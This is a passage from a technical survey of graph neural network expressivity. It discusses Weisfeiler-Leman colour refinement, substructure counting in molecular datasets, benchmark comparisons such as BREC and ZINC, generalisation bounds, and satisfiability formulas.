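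A wider margin, meaning a larger gap between the vectors of two classes, helps a network classify new graphs. Suppose all the vectors lie within a ball of radius $r$, and the classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. The VC dimension, the size of the largest set of graphs that classifiers with this margin can label in every possible way, then grows in proportion to $r^2/\lambda^2$. A lower value means fewer training examples are enough. Adding pattern counts to a network can therefore improve its predictions if they increase $\lambda$ by a larger factor than $r$. Franks and colleagues also show that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves a message-passing network's weights towards the largest margin. Their results concern classification, so they do not show that a network trained to predict counts will find an exact rule.

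Gradient descent can also fail to learn functions that a small network can represent exactly. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) constructs such functions from node degrees. Each function has a secret set of degrees, such as 2, 5 and 7, and outputs whether the number of nodes with one of these degrees is odd or even. One layer of message passing computes the degrees, and a small network can compute the output from them. Gradient descent learns from approximate averages over the data. On random graphs with edge probability 0.5, any method that learns this way needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with a power of the number of nodes.

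The secret set is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess gives no better predictions than a completely wrong one. Changing one degree in the set flips the answer on about half of the graphs, so the error cannot be used to tell which way to adjust the weights. The number of triangles, by contrast, correlates with simpler quantities such as the number of edges, so gradient descent can reduce the error from the start by learning this shortcut first. On larger random graphs the shortcut is nearly exact, so little error remains to push the network towards finding actual triangles.

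### When a program can count instead

Counting small patterns exactly takes little computation, so a network arguably doesn't need to learn it. To count triangles, a program goes through the edges, adds up the common neighbours of each edge's two ends, and divides by 3. The algorithm Campi and colleagues used to compute their true counts takes on the order of $Nd^{k-1}$ steps for patterns of $k$ nodes in a graph of $N$ nodes with maximum degree $d$. With 1,000 nodes and a maximum degree of 4, this comes to about 16,000 steps for three-node patterns and 64,000 for four-node patterns, compared with about a billion for one PPGN layer.

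The reply is convincing when someone wants the count itself, wants to supply the counts of a few known patterns as features, or needs to give a network the locations of the patterns. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) describes EB-GNN, which first lists every triangle with an exact algorithm. Its layers then pass messages along the edges and through the triangles. The network learns how to use the features of each triangle's three nodes, but not how to find the triangles. Each layer takes time proportional to the number of edges plus the number of triangles.

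A counting program is less useful when nobody knows in advance which patterns matter, because the number of possible patterns grows quickly with pattern size. Large patterns also take a lot of computation to count, since counting is hard in general when the pattern's size is not fixed. When researchers use counting to test whether training finds a rule that the architecture can represent, a fast exact algorithm helps, because they can check the network's answer on any graph.

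## Whether real graphs and prediction tasks need this power

CSL, SR25 and BREC contain graphs chosen because certain networks cannot tell them apart. How much this limitation matters outside these benchmarks depends on how often such graphs occur in real data, and on whether the properties people want to predict depend on substructures that message passing cannot count.

### Random graphs

In 1980 László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved that colour refinement identifies almost all graphs. Morris and colleagues put the theorem in terms of probability. If one picks a graph uniformly at random from all graphs on $n$ nodes, the probability that 1-WL separates it from every non-isomorphic graph goes to 1 as $n$ grows. Picking a graph this way amounts to tossing a fair coin for each possible edge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

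1. After one round, a node's colour records its degree. In almost every large graph, the nodes with the highest degrees all have different degrees, so each of them has a colour to itself.
2. Take the $3\log_2 n$ nodes of highest degree as landmarks. After the second round, the colour of any other node shows which landmarks are its neighbours. Two given nodes have the same landmark neighbours with probability of about $2^{-3\log_2 n}=n^{-3}$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of nodes, so the chance that any pair agrees is below about $1/(2n)$.
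3. Every node now has its own colour, and one more round records which colours are neighbours. Any graph with the same colours must be isomorphic.

For large $n$, the proof bounds the probability of failure by $n^{-1/7}$, which drops to 10% only at ten million nodes. Actual failures are much rarer. Wang and Zhang found that 1-WL confuses fewer than 1% of ten-node graphs.

1-WL cannot distinguish between regular graphs of the same size and degree, because every node has the same number of neighbors. However, Béla Bollobás showed in 1982 that 2-FWL, and hence 3-WL, identifies almost all regular graphs of any given degree. The strongly regular graphs in SR25 are therefore exceptional even among regular graphs.

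Neither theorem is very informative about molecules. In a uniformly random graph of 1,000 nodes, a typical node has about 500 neighbours, while a carbon atom has at most four. Molecules also repeat the same rings and chains, so researchers have to measure whether 1-WL can separate them.

### Graphs in common datasets

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran 1-WL on eleven datasets that earlier papers had used to test more powerful networks. Zopf measured the share of distinct graphs in each dataset that 1-WL separates from all others. Zopf also calculated an accuracy ceiling by grouping all graphs with the same colours and predicting the most common label in each group. No deterministic message-passing network with as many layers as 1-WL iterations can exceed this accuracy on the dataset.

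| Dataset | Graphs with no duplicate | Identified after one round | Identified after three rounds | Ceiling after three rounds | Ceiling ignoring edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 87% | 32.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 93.1% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 97% | 94.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| PROTEINS | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| DD (proteins) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB-B (actors) | 42% | 100% | 100% | 88.6% | 60.6% |
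| IMDB-M (actors) | 19% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% | 44.1% |

The ceilings on the IMDB datasets are low because many isomorphic graphs have different labels, not because of the limits of 1-WL. In IMDB-M, only 19% of the graphs have no isomorphic copy in the dataset. A network that solved graph isomorphism perfectly would have the same ceiling of 63.3%, so a gain on this dataset cannot come from separating more graphs.

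Later measurements agree with Zopf's. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) found that one round is enough for six common benchmarks, and that three rounds separate all or almost all instances in the rest. In *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025) checked seven molecular datasets, the largest with 522,837 non-isomorphic graphs, using only atom types as node features. 1-WL separates every non-isomorphic pair in all seven when it runs until the coloring is stable.

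Zopf concludes that message passing's limited expressivity does not limit its performance in practice, and that more expressive networks are unnecessary for good results. The measurements support a narrower claim. A high ceiling shows that a network could memorise the labels, and very crude information can be enough for that. On DD, a model that only counts the node types and ignores every edge already has a ceiling of 100%. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that DD does not require a graph at all. (That may even be right for some tasks. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, cite work by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues in which models that discard the graph structure beat sophisticated graph networks.)

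Zopf also trained one-layer networks to see how closely they could fit the data. On COLLAB, where one round of 1-WL limits accuracy to 98.0%, GIN reached 76.2%. The difficulty of training mattered far more on this dataset than the limit of 1-WL.

### How message passing counts patterns in molecules

Pellizzoni and colleagues found that ordinary message-passing networks count patterns in molecules quite accurately, including patterns they provably cannot count in general. The researchers tested 14 patterns: frequent trees of five or six nodes, frequent cyclic patterns of six or seven nodes, and the five-cycle. The network had four layers and treated each possible count as a class. On six of the seven datasets, the normalised error was at most 0.031 for every pattern. On Mutagenicity, the smallest dataset, it reached 0.167.

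The networks also ranked the possible counts fairly well. Their area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was at least 0.859 on the same six datasets. On ogbg-molpcba, which has about 430,000 distinct molecules, every error rounds to 0.000, but the AUC ranges from 0.902 to 0.998. The networks probably still have trouble with rare counts.

1-WL's ability to separate all the molecules does not explain this accuracy, because a network could use it to store one answer per molecule, which would be useless for new molecules. Pellizzoni and colleagues therefore look at the surroundings of each node. The number of copies of a pattern is a sum over nodes, and each node's share depends only on the part of the graph within $k$ steps of it, where $k$ is the radius of the pattern (1 for a triangle, 3 for a six-cycle). They call a set of graphs $(\ell,k)$-identifiable if any two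 nodes with the same colour after $\ell$ rounds have isomorphic surroundings up to distance $k$.

If this holds, a network with $\ell$ layers can count every pattern of radius up to $k$, induced or not. It computes the colour of each node, looks up the count for that colour, and adds up the counts. The pseudo-dimension of these networks, a version of the VC dimension for numerical outputs, is at most one more than the number of different colours and does not depend on the size of the graphs.

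The condition can fail, for example, with a triangle and a hexagon. 1-WL separates them because one has three nodes and the other six. But each node of the triangle has the same colour as each node of the hexagon, so a lookup table would have to give all these nodes the same triangle count. In a dataset where atoms with that colour occur only in six-atom rings, the table would always be right.

The next table shows how often the condition holds for $k=3$. Each cell gives the share of nodes whose colour determines their surroundings, then the share of graphs where this is true of every node.

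| Dataset | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC | 78% / 5% | 98% / 78% | 99.8% / 97% | 100% / 99.8% |
| Peptides-func | 71% / 0.4% | 96% / 14% | 99.3% / 55% | 99.9% / 91% |
| PCQM-Contact | 39% / 0.6% | 85% / 37% | 97.5% / 84% | 99.8% / 97% |

The theorem needs every node to satisfy the condition, and few of these datasets meet it exactly, so the figures are better read as explaining why the counts come out nearly right. The table also has entries only for colours that occurred in training. This fits the experiments of Campi and colleagues, in which even networks that can count exactly failed on altered graphs.

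For tree patterns, Pellizzoni and colleagues found a method that is closer to real counting. Message passing usually cannot tell whether a walk has reached a new atom or returned to an earlier one. Their algorithm uses the 1-WL colours to check:

1. Each node records which leaves of the pattern it could match.
2. Moving up the pattern, a node combines matches from different neighbours, one for each branch. Each match comes with the set of colours that it has used.
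3. The node rejects a combination if a repeated colour could mean that the same atom occurs twice. Two neighbours of the same node may share a colour, because the algorithm has already assigned them to different atoms.

A message-passing network can imitate these steps. The algorithm misses a copy of a pattern if two of the copy's nodes have the same colour where they need different ones. This always happens in regular graphs for patterns such as the four-node path. In ZINC and MCF-7, three rounds of colour refinement give nearly all copies of the tested patterns enough different colours. For some patterns, a share of the copies still fails the check however many rounds are run, and Pellizzoni and colleagues leave open how networks count those patterns even approximately.

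### Rings and molecular predictions

Jin and colleagues argue that many functions people want to learn depend on counts of patterns such as cycles. ZINC, the most common test in this literature, is a clear example from chemistry. For each of its 12,000 molecules, the model must predict a solubility score minus penalties, one of which is for rings of more than six atoms.

Message passing also cannot distinguish some real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-atom carbon rings that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-atom carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. In each, two adjacent carbons are bonded to three other carbons, and the remaining eight are bonded to two. Colour refinement cannot tell the molecules apart, so a message-passing network that receives only atoms and bonds must predict the same properties for both.

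In 2020, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, by Vijay Dwivedi and colleagues, reported a mean absolute error on ZINC of 0.387 for GIN and 0.256 for the more powerful PPGN, which took 335 seconds for each pass through the training data. A message-passing network with eigenvector features had a lower error than both, at 0.214. On ogbg-molhiv, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, simple and more powerful networks scored nearly the same.

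Node features may explain part of that tie. Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that some molecular datasets include node features that already encode patterns such as the six-cycle, and they removed these features from ogbg-molhiv before their tests. A network's inability to find rings matters less if the features already mark which atoms lie in rings. The 2020 meta-review of Chen and colleagues' substructure paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had already raised the previous section's objection that fast algorithms could count the patterns instead.

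Ma and colleagues list results on both BREC and ZINC for a range of recent networks. Their BREC comparison does not include GIN or PNA (a message-passing network that aggregates the neighbours in several ways at once), but neither can separate any of the BREC pairs.

| Network | BREC pairs separated | Error on ZINC |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0 | 0.526 |
| PNA | 0 | 0.188 |
| Graphormer | 79 | 0.122 |
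| 2-DRFWL | 209 | 0.077 |
| GRIT (graph transformer) | 218 | 0.059 |
| CKGConv (convolution on random-walk features) | 218 | 0.059 |
| SUN (subgraph network) | 223 | 0.083 |
| PPGT | 234 | 0.057 |
| SSWL+ (subgraph network) | 248 | 0.070 |
| I²-GNN | 281 | 0.083 |
| N²-GNN | 287 | 0.059 |

All the networks that go beyond 1-WL have lower errors than the two that do not. Among the eight that separate more than 200 pairs, though, the rank correlation between pairs separated and error is 0.01. I²-GNN separates 63 more pairs than GRIT, but its error is 40% higher. Ma and colleagues note that expressivity and performance on real tasks do not match.

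The table also shows that error depends on more than the ability to separate pairs. GIN and PNA both separate no pairs, but GIN's error is nearly three times as high. GIN's published errors, 0.387 and 0.526, differ by more than GIN's and PPGN's errors did in 2020. The networks in the table come from different papers and their designers tuned them separately, so small differences in error mean little.

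Results differ on other datasets. On PCQM4Mv2, which has 3.7 million molecules, Graphormer's error is 0.0864 and the smaller PPGT's is 0.0856, even though Graphormer separates 155 fewer BREC pairs. On ZINC, Graphormer's error is more than twice PPGT's. One explanation is that millions of examples make up for missing structural information, but Graphormer also has almost three times as many weights as this PPGT.

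Adding a node joined to all the others lowers GIN's error on PCQM4Mv2 from 0.1195 to 0.1083. This node does not help to separate regular graphs, but it lets distant atoms exchange information in two steps. It also adds weights to the model. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes the underlying problem with a ring in which information from a source node must reach a target node $r$ steps away. This takes at least $r$ layers, and trained networks increasingly fail at it as $r$ grows. An architecture that separates many graphs can still have this problem.

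The simple GCN is competitive on two tasks about peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Ma and colleagues used a revised experimental set-up from 2024, in which GCN's error on the structural task is 0.246, equal to GRIT's and close to PPGT's 0.245. On the other task, GCN beats two graph transformers. But on PascalVOC-SP, a dataset of image regions in the same collection, GCN scores only 0.21 against PPGT's 0.46. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve application areas and finds that people seldom deploy the architectures that top public leaderboards.

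1-WL separates every pair of molecules in ZINC, so the networks with lower errors than GIN cannot be better because they separate molecules that GIN confuses. Pellizzoni and colleagues conclude that expressivity does not explain the improvement, and suggest looking at how many examples a network needs and how easy it is to train. That seems right if expressivity means separating whole graphs. But the ability to count rings can affect how many examples a network needs. A message-passing network has to learn from examples which of its many node colours go with large rings, while a network that can count cycles could learn one rule that also works for colours it has never seen. The ZINC results are consistent with this, but they do not separate the effect of counting cycles from the effects of other differences between the networks.

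### Whether separating more graphs causes overfitting

More power could also make predictions worse. Ayday and colleagues give a standard bound for a network that has the lowest possible error on $m$ training graphs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error}\ \leq\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\text{error}(f)+O\Big(\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/m}\Big).$$

The first term is the error of the best network that the architecture $\mathcal F$ can represent. Separating more graphs can only lower it. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)$ measures how well the architecture can fit random labels on the training graphs. Separating more graphs tends to raise this term, because a network can fit opposite labels on two graphs only if it gives them different outputs. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) analyses this trade-off using the partition of graphs into colour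 classes, and *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) reports that the number of classes sets an upper limit on the complexity.

In 2023 Christopher Morris and colleagues made a similar connection for the VC dimension. Message-passing networks of unrestricted size can assign any combination of labels to graphs that 1-WL distinguishes from one another, but must give the same label to graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish. Their VC dimension on a finite set of possible graphs is therefore the number of classes into which 1-WL sorts the set.

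This seems to be a weak argument against stronger networks, at least for small graphs. Since 1-WL identifies more than 99% of ten-node graphs, an unlimited message-passing network can already memorise any labels for nearly all of them, and a network that separates every graph would raise the VC dimension by less than 1%. By this measure, both can overfit almost without limit. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* makes the related criticism that existing bounds are often vacuous and do not identify which features of the graphs determine the error.

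Margins give a more useful picture. As described in the previous section, a wider gap between classes lowers the number of examples a network needs, provided the data as a whole does not spread out as much. Franks and colleagues prove that adding pattern counts to 1-WL never brings two graphs closer together. They measure the similarity $k(G,H)$ of two graphs by taking the smaller of the two node counts for each colour and adding these up over all colours and $T$ rounds. The distance between two graphs of $n$ nodes is then

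$$\sqrt{2Tn-2k(G,H)}.$$

Suppose a colour occurs on four nodes in each of two graphs, which adds 4 to their similarity. If pattern counts split these nodes into groups of 3 and 1 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other, the nodes add only $1+1=2$, and the distance between the graphs grows. This happens whether or not the graphs have the same label. Ring counts should therefore help when molecules with different labels have different rings, and may do harm when the rings vary mostly among molecules with the same label.

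Maskey and colleagues tested this idea with networks of increasing power. They generated random graphs, added up the triangles and four-cycles in each, and trained the networks to predict whether the total was above or below the median. All the networks got more than 99% of the training labels right. The table shows their accuracy on new Erdős-Rényi graphs.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
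| Message passing with triangle counts | 86.6% |
| Message passing with counts of cycles of up to four nodes | 97.9% |
| Message passing with counts of cycles of up to seven nodes | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local 2-FGNN | 84.5% |

Maskey and colleagues conclude that moderately expressive networks generalise best and that the most expressive ones overfit. A simpler explanation for the large gap in the table is that two of the networks received the triangle and four-cycle counts as input, so they only had to add them and compare the total with a threshold. The subgraph network and the two local networks can count both patterns in theory, but had to learn how from labels that only indicated whether the total was above or below the threshold.

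The results give little evidence that power itself lowered accuracy. Local 2-FGNN's accuracy is 0.4 percentage points below that of message passing, which is less than its standard deviation of 1.35 points. The comparison between counts of substructures with up to four nodes and with up to seven is easier to interpret, because the networks differ only in their features. The unnecessary counts lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, about twice the standard deviation of either result.

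Their theory explains why unnecessary counts could hurt. Leaving out factors for the margin and the level of confidence, the bound has the form

$$\text{test error}\ \lesssim\ \text{training error}+\frac{\text{complexity}}{N^{2\alpha}}+C\,\xi,$$

where $N$ is the number of training graphs, $\alpha$ is below $\frac14$, and $C$ describes how quickly the labels change as the graphs change. The distance $\xi$ runs from the most isolated test graph to its nearest training graph. It compares the trees that 1-WL unrolls from the nodes, with any pattern counts attached. If the features include seven-cycles, two graphs that differ only in their seven-cycles are far apart, and $\xi$ grows even when the labels have nothing to do with seven-cycles.

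However, a larger upper bound does not prove that the error is larger. Maskey and colleagues report a bound on the order of $10^4$, against $10^{16}$ for an older one, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. They present the bounds as qualitative guidelines. On three real datasets of molecules, accuracy did fall as test graphs became less similar to the training set. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the training loss still went to zero, but the test error rose sharply. The networks could therefore memorise, and their success on the real labels depended on similar graphs having similar labels.

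### Satisfiability formulas

The evidence so far comes mostly from molecules, whose different elements and irregular shapes help 1-WL tell them apart. Logical formulas can be much more regular. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) asks whether networks as powerful as 1-WL could in principle find assignments that make formulas true. It turns each formula into a graph of terms and clauses, much as EXP does.

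A message-passing network that outputs "true" or "false" at each node must give the same answer to nodes of the same colour. Peltonen and Wattenhofer therefore took formulas that have a solution, added the requirement that terms of the same colour be equal, and used a conventional solver to check whether a solution remained. If none remains, no such network can output a solution, but a network might still fail to learn one that does remain.

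Nearly all randomly generated formulas passed, usually after three or four rounds. The exceptions were 2.0% of the formulas about finding cliques and 0.3% of another family. Only 234 of the 448 formulas from the international competition for satisfiability solvers passed, and 38 of the 69 families contained failures. The competition formulas come from applications such as scheduling, cryptography and circuit checking, and include some that people designed to be hard. Researchers often train networks on random formulas because they are easy to generate, but testing only those would not have revealed how often the competition formulas fail.

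It does not follow that a network with the power of 3-WL would solve the other 214. Consider the formula

$$(x_1\vee x_2)\wedge(\bar x_1\vee\bar x_2),$$

which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. All four terms have the same colour, so the added requirement makes $x_1$ equal to its own negation, and the formula fails the test. But the formula is also perfectly symmetric. Exchanging every variable with its negation swaps the two clauses and leaves the graph unchanged, so even a network that separates all non-isomorphic graphs must treat $x_1$ and $\bar x_1$ alike. Peltonen and Wattenhofer trace some failures on the clique formulas to symmetries of this kind. The test does not show how many of the competition failures have the same cause and how many a stronger network could avoid.

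A solver can break such a symmetry by setting one variable and running the network again. In the small example, making $x_1$ true settles the rest. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that this does not always work. For any $k$, they use the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction to build pairs of formulas, one with a solution and one without, that k-WL cannot tell apart. For $k\geq4$, if a solver sets up to $\lfloor k/2\rfloor-1$ variables in one formula, some matching choice in the other leaves 1-WL unable to distinguish the two. With $k=20$, a solver could set nine variables and a message-passing network still could not tell whether the remaining formula has a solution.
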